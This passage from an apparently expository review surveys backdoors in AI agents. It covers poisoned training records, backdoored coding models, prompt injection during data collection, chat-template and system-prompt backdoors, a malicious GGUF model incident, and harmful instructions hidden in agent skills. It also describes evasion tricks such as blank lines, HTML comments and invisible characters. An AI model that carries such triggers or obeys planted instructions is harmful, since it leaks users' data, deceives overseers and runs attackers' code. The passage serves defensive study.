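Trigger length made no consistent difference. The researchers suggest that the model needs more examples to learn random strings because they lack the patterns of natural language. With the 100-token random trigger, raising the poison rate from 5% to 25% also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 21.6% to 11.4%, a drop that a buyer might well notice.

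This comparison covers only one passage and one kind of random string, so it doesn't establish a general rule. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* contains a similar contrast. In its 4-billion-parameter agents, a trigger made of ordinary-looking file paths set off a harmful command on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% for a string of rare characters. Both figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. The test put the rare string at some disadvantage, because it appeared in a scrap of unrelated context, while the path was part of the user's own request. Paths that the model had never seen in the poisoned text also worked.

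Defenders who search for strange strings would miss the triggers that worked best. But these triggers carry some risk for the attacker, because ordinary text is more likely to appear by accident and expose the backdoor.

### Starting from a backdoored base model

In the second route, the attacker needs no access to the buyer's data. The attacker publishes a model with a backdoor, and the buyer fine-tunes it on clean records. Boisvert and colleagues took models trained with poison rates of 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, then trained them further on clean data only.

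For τ-Bench, the clean data sets had 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples. Each included 70 airline records, and the rest were general examples of tool use. Attack success stayed above 90% throughout, and it was still 100% after training a LoRA adapter on 500 or 1,000 clean examples. For WebArena, the researchers gave the defender a better chance by using the same data source that had carried the poison, with every poisoned record removed. Attack success was still 100% after thousands of examples. The agents at first got better at their ordinary tasks, so the buyer would have thought the training was going well.

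Similarly, Li and colleagues write that retraining on clean data hardly reduced the success of BadAgent, an earlier attack from 2024 that was among the first on agents.

However, the word "persistent" needs caution for two reasons. First, the τ-Bench models began with far more than the 100 poisoned records that were enough to install a backdoor, and the full clean training used a learning rate only a tenth as high as the one that had installed it. Both choices made the backdoor more likely to survive. Second, clean records without the trigger, like the clean reviews in the kettle example, do not change the triggered behaviour.

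*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) found that training works much better when it interferes with the backdoor more directly. Several of the researchers had also worked on *Malice in Agentland*. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so they train a second backdoor into the model with a known trigger, then train it away, hoping that this also removes the unknown one.

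Across 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, adding a second backdoor chosen by the defender erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In 19 of the remaining cases, the attacker's trigger still worked but set off the defender's chosen action instead. Training the second backdoor away then left the original with a success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. In models with two to four original backdoors, adding the second backdoor erased only about 36% of the originals.

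Huang and colleagues tested their method on one model and one benchmark, so buyers cannot yet rely on it. But their results suggest that agent backdoors survive ordinary fine-tuning because it does not affect them, rather than because they are especially hard to remove.

The effect of poisoned data also depends on the training stage at which it is introduced. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compared ordinary prose that stated a link between trigger and command with imitation transcripts of an agent acting on that link. After clean instruction tuning and two further training stages, the prose produced the 92.7% success rate for file paths, while the transcripts produced 3.2%. Imitation records were therefore much less effective in pretraining, although real ones work very well in fine-tuning. One possible reason is that the transcripts used different chat formats from the finished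 agent, so the model had learned to imitate conversations in formats that were not used later.

### A manipulated environment

Boisvert and colleagues call the third route environment poisoning. The attacker never touches the dataset or the model. Many developers now collect records by having a strong teacher model browse websites or use tools, then train a smaller student model on what the teacher did. An attacker who controls one of those websites or tools can plant text that instructs the teacher to do something harmful. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it was only supposed to read. If the teacher follows the instructions, its harmful action goes into the records, and the student learns to copy it.

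In the τ-Bench version, the attacker controlled one tool and put the instruction in the text it returned. This produced 200 poisoned records out of 4,000. In the WebArena version, the instruction was in a part of the page that a human visitor wouldn't see. The teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, explored websites without a set goal. A second copy of the model then wrote a goal to match the teacher's actions, and a third judged whether the actions made sense for that goal. Only records with high scores went into the dataset, but 1,242 of its roughly 54,000 records (2.3%) were still poisoned. The two checks were meant to remove confused or pointless browsing, so they could miss a leak if the agent went on to work competently.

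The trained students leaked data in 100% of τ-Bench tests and 91.65% of WebArena tests. They again looked like improvements because they completed more ordinary tasks than before training. The τ-Bench student's completion rate rose from 22.6% to 43.8%, and the WebArena student's rose from 0.6% to 16.3%.

An obvious objection is that this is only prompt injection. At test time, the researchers showed the student the same planted text that had fooled the teacher, instruction and all, so perhaps any model would have obeyed it. They checked this by showing the text to the students without the poisoned training:

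| Benchmark | Attack success before training | After training on poisoned records |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 17% | 100% |
| WebArena | 41% | 91.65% |

The planted text alone usually failed as an attack, but after the training it nearly always worked. Every copy of the trained agent would carry this weakness, whereas an ordinary prompt injection affects only the session in which the model reads it.

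The objection still has some force. The attacker must put the planted text in front of the finished agent, and that text still openly contains an instruction. The experiment shows that poisoned records can make an agent much more obedient to a particular injection, but not that this route can produce a backdoor with an innocent-looking trigger, as the first route did. A student trained on clean records would also have been a better comparison than an untrained one. The untrained WebArena student could complete almost none of its tasks, so it may have failed to carry out the attacker's instructions because of the same lack of skill. Some of the rise from 41% could therefore come from greater general competence. That explanation is less convincing for τ-Bench, where the untrained student was more capable and the rise was much larger.

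How practical the attack is depends on what the attacker controls. The maker of a tool that the teacher calls in many tasks could affect 5% of the records fairly easily. The owner of one website among millions probably couldn't, unless the developer was collecting records from a short list of sites that included that website.

Screening the records before training would have given a developer little protection, because the four guardrail models that Boisvert and colleagues tried missed most of the poisoned records in all but one test.

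### Backdoored coding agents

*Malice in Agentland* trained models only to imitate records. Agent developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that pass an automatic check. Boisvert and colleagues predicted that reinforcement learning would not remove a backdoor, because an agent can leak data and still complete its task.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Kerkoporta*, a study of coding agents. Their attacker trains a model privately and publishes it, so users never see the training records. The researchers used Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal machine, and about 2,400 clean records of solved coding tasks. One payload deleted the user's working files, another leaked the commands the user typed, and the third gave an outsider access to the machine.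 For the main tests, the researchers placed the trigger in five public code repositories that the models had not trained on and gave the agent a harmless job in each, such as summarising the project. They ran every test 20 times.

The attack required much more poison on these models than on the customer service agents. Syros and colleagues measured poison as a percentage of the clean records, and tested the lower rates with the payload that leaked commands. At rates up to 10% (about 240 poisoned records), the attack never worked in the unfamiliar repositories, though it sometimes worked on tasks like those in the training data. At 25%, the average success rate ranged from 32.7% to 63.4%, depending on the model and payload. At 50%, it ranged from 84.1% to 94.8%.

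It isn't clear why 100 records were enough in one study but 240 were not enough in the other. The coding tasks were longer, and the models had already been through much more training. The trigger was an arbitrary keyword, which may have been harder to learn than prose. Syros and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters, while the customer service agents had all their weights updated. The number of records needed matters less to this attacker than to somebody slipping records into a shared dataset, because nobody else will check how many this attacker used.

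The false trigger rate (the share of runs without the trigger in which the payload still appeared) was zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, payload and the two higher poison rates. In the twelfth it was 5%, because the agent produced the payload in a quarter of these runs in one of the five repositories. A buyer who tested that model only in the other four would have missed the problem.

Installing the backdoor made the models worse at coding, and Syros and colleagues used a short period of reinforcement learning to repair them. The next table gives average scores on two coding benchmarks, TerminalBench-Lite and SWE-bench Verified, along with attack success for the payload that leaked commands.

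| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4B, backdoored | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9B, backdoored | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

As predicted, attack success barely changed in either model. The smaller model ended with an attack success rate of 96.2% and scored higher on TerminalBench-Lite than the original model, so someone choosing between the two on that benchmark would have picked the backdoored one.

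However, the paper's claim that reinforcement learning recovers "most or all" of the lost performance is too strong for the larger model. Its scores hardly improved, and they appear to recover only if one excludes the runs that exceeded the time limit, which a user would surely count as failures. The original models also had no extra reinforcement learning in this comparison, so the smaller model's gain on TerminalBench-Lite doesn't mean that a backdoor doesn't reduce performance. A clean copy given the same training might have done better still.

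The attack's success also varies with the coding tool in which the model is tested. The poisoned records came from Claude Code, and the researchers also ran the backdoored models in two other tools, Pi and Codex. Average attack success in Claude Code was 97.0% for the smaller model and 91.0% for the larger. It fell to 74.0% and 77.0% in Pi, and to 37.3% and 63.0% in Codex, which issues commands differently.

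An attacker can also create this dependence deliberately. In a further experiment, the backdoor worked only if the agent had a particular tool that comes with Claude Code. With that tool, the attack success rate was 62.8% for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger. It was zero for both when the tool was missing or the model ran in Pi. A reviewer who tested the model in a simplified setup, as benchmark testers often do, could use the right trigger and still not detect the backdoor.

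## Hidden instructions in custom assistants and chat templates

Each backdoor described so far requires an attacker to train it into a model's weights or get the victim to do so. Similar behaviour is possible without changing the weights. The builder of a custom assistant can add a sentence to its system prompt, and anyone who repackages a model file can add a few lines to its chat template.

### How an instruction can act as a backdoor

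A custom assistant differs from the general chatbot only in its system prompt and any files and tools the builder has attached. OpenAI is retiring its GPTs, but Google offers a similar product called Gems, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*.

Suppose the travel company from the earlier example uses a custom assistant to label its hotel reviews. The honest part of the prompt, s, describes the task. A dishonest builder adds an instruction, b, to call a review positive whenever it mentions a certain hotel chain. If x is a review, y the label and w the model's weights, the two kinds of backdoor compare as follows:

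- trained backdoor: p(y given s, x), computed with altered weights w′
- instruction backdoor: p(y given s, b, x), computed with the original weights w

Yan and colleagues trained a model to answer as if someone had added an instruction to the user's message. Here the instruction is actually present, but only the builder and the provider can read it. Most reviews don't mention the chain, so an ordinary accuracy test misses this backdoor for the same reason that it misses a trained one.

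### Triggers by word, sentence structure and meaning

Zhang and colleagues published the first study of this attack in 2024. They tested six models on five classification datasets: film reviews, text messages that might be spam, news articles, encyclopaedia entries and product reviews. Each prompt contained the task, the backdoor instruction, four correctly labelled examples and the text to classify.

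The researchers tried three kinds of trigger. The first was a meaningless word that they inserted into the text. The second was an opening subordinate clause, which they added by paraphrasing the test texts with software. The third was the topic of the text, which required no changes to the text. With the topic trigger, the task was always to judge whether the text was positive or negative.

The table shows results for news articles. With the word and structure triggers, the payload was to label any article "Sports", and guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With the topic trigger, the payload was to call every article about sport negative, and guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The accuracy figures are for the word trigger.

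| Model | Accuracy, honest prompt | Accuracy, backdoored prompt | Attack success, word | Attack success, structure | Attack success, topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.7% | 81.1% | 96.7% | 87.5% | 83.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.2% | 86.1% | 75.5% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 87.0% | 85.4% | 82.3% | 71.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.2% | 89.6% | 100% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4 | 95.8% | 94.5% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
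| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.3% | 90.8% | 99.8% | 98.3% | 100% |

The attacks were less effective on other datasets. On product reviews, the word trigger made Mixtral choose the toys category only 29.3% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The topic trigger worked badly when the model had trouble recognising the topic. When the trigger was a non-spam text message, the attack on GPT-4 succeeded 58.5% of the time with one payload and 69.0% with the other, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

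Zhang and colleagues conclude that the backdoors leave ordinary performance intact. This is mostly true of the word and structure triggers, but GPT-3.5's accuracy on ordinary inputs was about 63% in the experiment with non-spam messages, compared with 89.0% under an honest prompt. Part of that gap may arise because the lower figure covers only spam messages.

The more capable models were generally easier to attack, presumably because they follow instructions better. The difference was largest when the backdoor was in a long prompt. On film reviews, lengthening the prompt from 61 words to 1,084 cut attack success from 96.7% to 48.3% for Llama 2, while GPT-4 stayed at 100%. The attack also worked on tasks other than classification. When the payload was a refusal to help, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku refused every triggered request for a translation or a summary. When the researchers added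 the same payload to the published prompt of a real writing assistant, it refused 85% of triggered requests, and the quality score of its other summaries barely changed (0.372 compared with 0.374).

### Checking the instructions

A provider can read every system prompt on its platform, so Zhang and colleagues proposed having a language model check prompts before publication. They took 198 real prompts from the GPT Store and added a backdoor instruction with a word trigger to each. In one version of the test, the model checked the purpose of the whole prompt. In the version they recommend, it checked whether any single sentence tried to manipulate the output under certain conditions.

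| Check | Checking model | Backdoored prompts flagged | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 25.3% |
| Whole prompt | GPT-4 | 84.8% | 25.3% |
| Each sentence | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 5.8% |
| Each sentence | GPT-4 | 100% | 7.7% |

Checking each sentence worked much better, but false alarms would still be a serious problem in a large store. If 3,000 of 3 million assistants had such a backdoor, GPT-3.5 would flag all 3,000 and about 174,000 without one, so fewer than 2% of the flagged assistants would have a backdoor. A harmless prompt may also contain many conditional rules, such as what to do when a customer asks for a refund. The perfect detection rate was measured on openly worded backdoors, which are the easiest to recognise.

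The second defence was for users, who can't read the prompt. They add a sentence before each input telling the model to ignore the special instruction and do only the stated task. This lowered the word trigger's success on GPT-3.5 only from 99.8% to 98.5%. For the topic trigger, the researchers report an average fall from 98.0% to 61.7% in the five models other than GPT-4. How much weight that result deserves is unclear, because their main experiments put attack success for the same dataset, topic and payload at between 49.0% and 87.5% in those models. The added sentence also referred to the backdoor by its heading in the prompt, which a real user wouldn't know.

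Users can also screen their inputs for words that look out of place. An existing tool found the word trigger in 96% or 97% of cases on three of the datasets, but in only 25% of text messages. It found the sentence-structure trigger in no more than 22% of cases on any dataset, and it can't detect a topic trigger because the text contains nothing unusual.

Chen and colleagues repeated both kinds of inspection in 2026 with a newer model, running every test five times. They gave GPT-5.4 the role of the platform's auditor and asked it whether each set of instructions contained a backdoor. They also deployed the instructions as custom GPTs and, as a suspicious user might, asked each assistant whether it showed signs of a backdoor.

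They used the three kinds of backdoor from the 2024 study and two more that exploit the model's reasoning on arithmetic problems. In one of the two, the prompt's worked examples include a false step that the model learns to copy. In the other, the trigger is a pattern in the model's own working, so it does not have to appear in the user's question.

| Type of backdoor | Missed by the auditor | Missed by questioning the assistant |
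|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule (word, structure or topic) | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden in the reasoning | 20% | 40% |

Neither check raised a false alarm on the clean versions, but this doesn't show that false alarms are no longer a problem. Every rate is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that each one comes from very few different prompts, perhaps a single prompt tested five times. A sample that small could easily miss a false alarm rate of 6%.

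It is surprising that simply asking the assistant works, since the question doesn't set off the trigger. It probably works because the model's instructions are in its context when it answers, so it can report them without first misbehaving. A model with a backdoor in its weights has no such text in its context. Chen and colleagues also found that automatically refined instructions often escaped both checks.

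### What surveys of the GPT Store counted

These experiments show what a malicious builder could do, but not how often anyone does it. *GPTracker* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of the GPT Store. Between March and October 2024, the researchers searched the store every two weeks for 10,000 common English words and collected 755,297 GPTs. A language model scored each one for signs of 11 kinds of prohibited use, such as fraud or hate speech, and two people reviewed the 3,166 with the highest scores. The reviewers agreed that 2,051 broke OpenAI's policies, or 0.27% of all the GPTs collected.

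Most of these assistants weren't deceiving their users. The reviewers judged each one by its name, description and example prompts, so an assistant had to advertise what it did to be counted. The largest group, with 710 assistants, concerned illegal activity, and many of the 544 in the fraud group offered to disguise AI-written text as human work. The one hidden prompt that the researchers describe extracting contained text meant to override the model's refusals, which was what the assistant's users wanted. After the researchers reported 1,804 of the assistants to OpenAI, 1,316 disappeared from the store within two weeks.

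A separate search came closer to finding assistants that mislead their users. Shen and colleagues checked the web domains on the listings and found 50 that at least four security companies rated as malicious. These domains appeared on 446 GPTs, many of which posed as ordinary services. One builder had published 80 assistants, including a coding helper and a logo designer, whose pages linked to a suspected malware site. Users had interacted with that builder's assistants 139,435 times, though nobody knows how many followed the link.

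Neither figure is a count of backdoors. The researchers couldn't read the system prompts, and each of their four accounts could send only 40 messages every three hours, so asking every GPT one question would have taken four to six years. They acknowledge that they would have missed a malicious assistant with an innocent description and no suspicious link, which is how a competent attacker would present one.

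The other large survey tested whether users could make honestly built assistants misbehave, rather than looking for malicious assistants. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled about 5% of a list of 349,000 GPTs, and 14,904 of those sampled were still available. They tried seven attacks, such as asking for prohibited material as part of a role-play or asking for help with a phishing message. More than 95% of the assistants lacked adequate protection, and 31.36% failed all seven tests.

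This does not mean that 95% of GPTs are dangerous to their users, and much of the weakness does not come from the builders. *Towards Safer Chatbots*, a smaller study from 2025, found that 58.7% of 782 custom GPTs gave at least one answer that broke OpenAI's policies, but most of these violations originated in the underlying GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, and customisation tended to amplify them.

About 92% of the assistants that Ogundoyin and colleagues tested revealed their system prompts. This weakness exposes an honest builder's private work, but it could also help a cautious user who suspects a backdoor, since it may be the only way to read the instructions. The user would still have no way to confirm that the text was complete.

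### How a chat template can carry a backdoor

A company that writes its own system prompt and runs a model on its own computers avoids the risk of a dishonest assistant builder, but it may still use a chat template written by a stranger. A chat template is a script that arranges the messages into the text the model reads. It can contain conditional statements because legitimate features such as tool use need them.

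Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, turned such a condition into a backdoor. If T(m) is the text that the original template produces from a conversation m, the altered template produces:

- the attacker's instruction followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger
- T(m) alone, otherwise

The change took fewer than ten lines in templates that can be hundreds of lines long. The inserted instruction comes before the company's own system prompt, where instructions have the most authority over the model. The chat window doesn't show it, and a filter that checks the user's message won't find it because the template adds it later.

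The researchers tested 18 models from seven families in four programs for running models. When the trigger was present, a payload that produced plausible wrong answers cut accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. Another payload, which added a web address chosen by the attacker, succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers found no measurable change in performance when the trigger was absent.

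They also used altered templates to hijack agents in 3,868 test runs, and none of the defences included in the two benchmarks stopped the attack. This is weak evidence about the quality of those defences, because they guard against instructions in the material an agent reads, and the template put its instruction into the prompt itself. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the altered files.

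The way people share models for home use gives attackers a large opportunity. Most people use GGUF, a format that packs the compressed weights and the template into one file. Laboratories typically release the full-size weights, and volunteers convert them. By April 2026, Hugging Face had over 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them. A person spending five minutes on each template could read them all in about 260 hours, which is far more practical than looking for backdoors in 1.8 million sets of weights.

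### The malicious files of November 2026

In July 2025, the security company Pillar Security demonstrated poisoned GGUF templates in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, but for over a year nobody reported an attacker using one. *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson's survey for the software company Splunk, examined the 156,838 GGUF models that Hugging Face listed in January 2026. Removing duplicates left about 50 templates worth reading, and none was malicious. Hodgkinson called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited".

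*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. The scan examined 572,184 templates, according to *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) on the news site ThreatRoundup. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, all advertised as "uncensored" versions of known models. By the next day they had 2,428 downloads.

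Three of the models, with 482 downloads in total, followed the pattern that Fogel and colleagues had tested. When the user's message contained a very common phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction for any agent with access to the Windows command line to download a script and run it out of sight. The attack could succeed only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

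The other two models, with 1,946 downloads, had no trigger. Their template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command, and their files had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software for running models does not read. If a user copied the command and ran it, the command extracted the program from the model file and started it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. Loading the model did not start the program. A command at the top of every reply is much easier to notice than a conditional backdoor, but someone new to running models might take it for a set-up step.

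The headline's "victims" is misleading, as Düzgün also writes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many people ran the command, but the number of infected computers is probably much smaller than 2,428. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report on the case, explains that the account uploaded the two files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates only on the 26th. Anyone who downloaded a file before then received the hidden program but not the instruction to start it, and the download count ended a day after the change.

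By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick found an identical copy of one file still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had 173 downloads. Five models in 3.27 million is a tiny share but a minimum, because the scan could find only files that matched its rules and did not cover private repositories or other sites.

Hodgkinson's survey is consistent with this scan, since the malicious files didn't exist in January. But his method would have missed a program at the end of a file because, to save time, it downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which is enough to read the template.

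Someone who downloads a model can check its template by comparing it with the one from the laboratory that made the model. The comparison should use the template inside the downloaded file, because Pillar Security showed that a repository can display a clean template online while the file contains a different one. A difference is a reason to read the template but doesn't prove an attack. Hodgkinson found that most mismatches came from people adapting templates to different software.

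A poisoned template is also much easier to remove than a backdoor in the weights. The user can remove the inserted instruction without retraining by telling the software to use a trusted template. Any program attached to the file remains until someone deletes or rebuilds it. Düzgün released a free tool that checks for poisoned templates and attached programs without running the model, and writes a clean copy with the same weights. KIberblick had not tested the tool, which was two days old, and advised readers to inspect its code before using it.

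## Skill packages that give harmful instructions to AI agents

Malicious instructions are easier to plant in a skill than in a chat template, because a skill is supposed to contain instructions from a stranger, whereas users don't expect to find them in a template. The agent reads a skill's instructions as advice on how to do the user's task, and it often has the tools to carry them out.

### How an agent loads a skill

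An agent chooses a skill by its metadata before loading the skill's instructions. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) write in *MalSkillBench* that the agent reads the metadata of every installed skill when a session starts, so part of each skill reaches the agent even if the user never needs that skill.

A skill acts through the agent, so it can use whatever the agent can use. According to the security company Snyk, this includes the command line, the user's files, stored passwords and keys, email and messaging accounts, and memory that lasts between sessions. When Snyk looked at ClawHub, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account could publish there, and nobody reviewed what they published.

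The model also gives these instructions more weight than it should give a stranger's text. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillsMetric* that the software typically passes SKILL.md to the model as if the user had written it. The model then cannot reliably tell the skill author's wishes from the user's.

### Harm in instructions and harm in scripts

Liu and colleagues found examples of both in public registries. One was an arithmetic skill whose calculation script also gave an outsider control of the user's machine. This is ordinary malware distributed as a skill, and a programmer who read the script could find it.

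The instructions in an email skill told the agent to send a blind copy of certain messages to the attacker without asking or telling the user. The agent did this with its normal email tool, so there was no malicious program to find.

Some skills combine instructions with a malicious script. An attacker copied a legitimate skill for making slides and added three lines to the original 484. The new lines told the agent to run a backup script, which uploaded the user's file to an outside server. Someone who read only the instructions might think the backup was sensible.

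### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues narrowed their January 2026 collection in three stages.

The first was a static check, which reads files without running them. The researchers wrote 14 patterns for suspicious behaviour, such as collecting passwords or downloading and running a program, and searched every SKILL.md and script for them. Because the wording of harmful instructions varies widely, they also used GPT-5.2 to look for text that overrode the user, hid directives or pushed the agent towards unsafe actions. This stage flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%.

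The screening would have missed any malicious skill that fitted none of its patterns, and the researchers treated the other 94,093 skills as probably benign. They examined 150 of these for a later test, after replacing 12 on which the two reviewers disagreed. Even if all 150 were clean, a sample that small could not rule out that 2% of the 94,093 were malicious, which would mean about 1,900 more malicious skills.

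In the second stage, the researchers ran all 4,287 skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment where software can do no real damage. They planted fake credentials and recorded network traffic, file access and system calls. They tried each skill several times with different inputs, within a limit of 60 seconds, and 762 skills did something suspicious. A sandbox misses harm that starts after the test ends, needs a particular kind of machine or requires a second session. Some malware also detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful while inside it.

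Finally, two researchers independently reviewed the 762 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, which required both to think malice at least probable. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with good reasons for behaviour that looks alarming, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's security. Some contained dormant or unfinished code, which the reviewers could not confirm as an attack because it had done nothing harmful when run.

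The registries removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them, which gives the verdicts some independent support. The paper also reports a precision of 99.6%, meaning that nearly everything the full process labelled malicious was malicious. This figure is weaker evidence because the malicious half of the test set came from the 157 skills the process had already confirmed, and the benign half came from skills that had raised no static alarm.

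The 157 confirmed malicious skills are clearly a minimum, but the number of missed skills is much less certain. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 skills that they had flagged but not confirmed, and judged that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the test, 1.9% were attacks needing several sessions, and 4.9% were legitimate security tools. If the same percentages applied to all 4,130 and every skill in the first two groups were malicious, the total would be about 4,085, or 4.2% of the collection. But a script that waits for a condition isn't necessarily an attack, and the total is hard to believe because the static check would then have been right about 95% of the time. It also fits poorly with the finding that most of the 605 rejected skills were benign.

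### Data thieves and agent hijackers

Liu and colleagues divide most of the 157 confirmed skills into two types. The 110 "Data Thieves" make the agent download and run outside code, usually to steal credentials. The 16 "Agent Hijackers" try to override the agent's instructions and safety rules. Eight skills did both, fewer than the 18 or so expected by chance. A monitor for suspicious programs could catch Data Thieves but miss Agent Hijackers.

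The split between the two types may be less general than it looks, because one actor made 85 of the 157 skills. Each of the 85 impersonated a different brand, but they shared 26 identical lines, including an assurance that the user's credentials would never leave the machine. 83 of them combined credential theft with downloaded code. Counting every copy separately makes data theft look more common and the two types look more distinct.

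The researchers labelled 632 "vulnerabilities" across the 157 skills, using the word for each separate harmful technique, even a deliberate one. They found 532 of these (84.2%) in SKILL.md, 8.5% in scripts, and the rest in configuration files and elsewhere.

SKILL.md files contained 532 of the 632 harmful items (84.2%), but these were not all written instructions, because a SKILL.md file can also contain commands for the agent to run. Liu and colleagues class only 209 of the 632 (33.1%) as instruction-level patterns, so at least 323 of the 532 were something else, such as a command to download a program. The location still matters to anyone building a scanner, because one that read only script files would cover less than a tenth of the evidence.

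The researchers found 115 skills with behaviour that nobody could have inferred from the public description. Nearly half of these hidden features were undisclosed network connections, and 18.4% were conditional triggers, which are backdoors in the same sense as those trained into a model's weights. Only 15 skills disguised their code, so comparing a skill's description with its actual behaviour should catch more than searching for disguised code.

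### Why prevalence estimates range from 0.16% to 26.1%

The 157 skills are 0.16% of the collection, and other counts are far higher. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed from OpenClaw's first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. OffSeq's *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* reports an audit by Koi Security. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* counts serious security problems, including unintentional ones. *Agent Skills in the Wild*, an earlier paper that Liu and colleagues cite, counts skills with any potentially risky pattern.

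Two other large counts come from *MalSkills* (2026) and VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). For *MalSkills*, Wang, Wang and colleagues built a detector and ran it on seven registries. VirusTotal is a malware-scanning service owned by Google.

| Who counted | What they counted | Where they looked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Malicious after sandbox run and manual review | 98,380 skills in two registries | 0.16% |
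| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Flagged by a detector, then confirmed by hand | 150,108 skills in seven registries | 0.27% |
| Snyk | Confirmed malicious payloads | 3,984 marketplace skills | 1.9% |
| Koi Security | Malicious in an audit | 2,857 ClawHub skills | 11.9% |
| Snyk | At least one critical security issue | 3,984 marketplace skills | 13.4% |
| Bitdefender | Carrying a malicious payload | Early OpenClaw skills | about 17% |
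| VirusTotal | Malicious by its own analysis | 35,878 skills submitted to it | 18.5% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | At least one potentially risky pattern | Major marketplaces | 26.1% |

Snyk's two rows have the same sample size, but the larger count is seven times the smaller because they use different definitions. A critical issue can be an honest mistake by the author. The 26.1% figure uses an even broader definition, so it does not measure the share of skills that are attacks.

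Much of the remaining gap comes from sampling. Liu and colleagues used registries that mainly index skills found in public code repositories, so their sample includes many ordinary skills. ClawHub accepts uploads, and attackers uploaded skills in bulk while it was still small. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and traced 81% of them to two accounts. Koi's 341 skills were 11.9% of the 2,857 it audited, but they would be only 0.5% of ClawHub's 68,096 listings in July. VirusTotal's sample contains only what people chose to submit, so its 18.5% isn't an estimate of the rate in any registry.

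These percentages don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, because they count each skill once, however many people download it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of skills reached 1.7 million downloads after attackers cloned existing skills and added malicious code later.

### What VirusTotal found hidden in skills

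VirusTotal's October 2026 analysis supports the view that instructions matter as much as code. Of the 6,637 skills VirusTotal classed as malicious, 62% contained no malicious code and were harmful because of their plain-language instructions.

Most of these skills hid nothing. Anyone who opened the files could see the harmful instruction, though the author might have made it sound routine. In 90 skills, or 1.4% of the malicious ones, the text that a reviewer would normally see differed from the text that the agent read. VirusTotal found three kinds of concealment:

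- **Blank space (56 skills).** The instruction comes after 78 to 825 blank lines, so a reviewer may think the file has ended. One skill for looking up World Health Organization data had a last line, after 733 blank lines, that told the agent to report a malaria figure as zero.
- **HTML comments (28 skills).** GitHub and marketplace pages don't display text marked as a comment, but the agent reads the raw file. One code-security checklist used a comment to make the agent download and run a script.
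- **Invisible characters (6 skills).** Some characters take up no space on the screen. Attackers can write a whole message in them, or scatter them through a visible sentence so that a keyword search fails. Some of these six were harmless demonstrations.

These counts are minimums, because VirusTotal included a skill only if the instruction it had flagged was in the hidden part. Reviewers should read the raw file to the end. Scanning software should remove invisible characters and collapse blank lines before running other checks.

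VirusTotal also warns about skills that write to an agent's memory or configuration files, since the added text can keep influencing the agent after the user removes the skill. It gives no count of these skills, because legitimate skills refer to the same files and simple rules could not distinguish them from malicious ones.

Hiding the instructions may have a drawback for the attacker. When Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills and ran them, 62.5% of those with hidden instructions passed their check, compared with 89.7% of those in which the whole skill served as a disguise. The check also passed skills whose instructions the agent noticed and refused, so neither figure shows how often real attacks succeed.

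### How well detectors work

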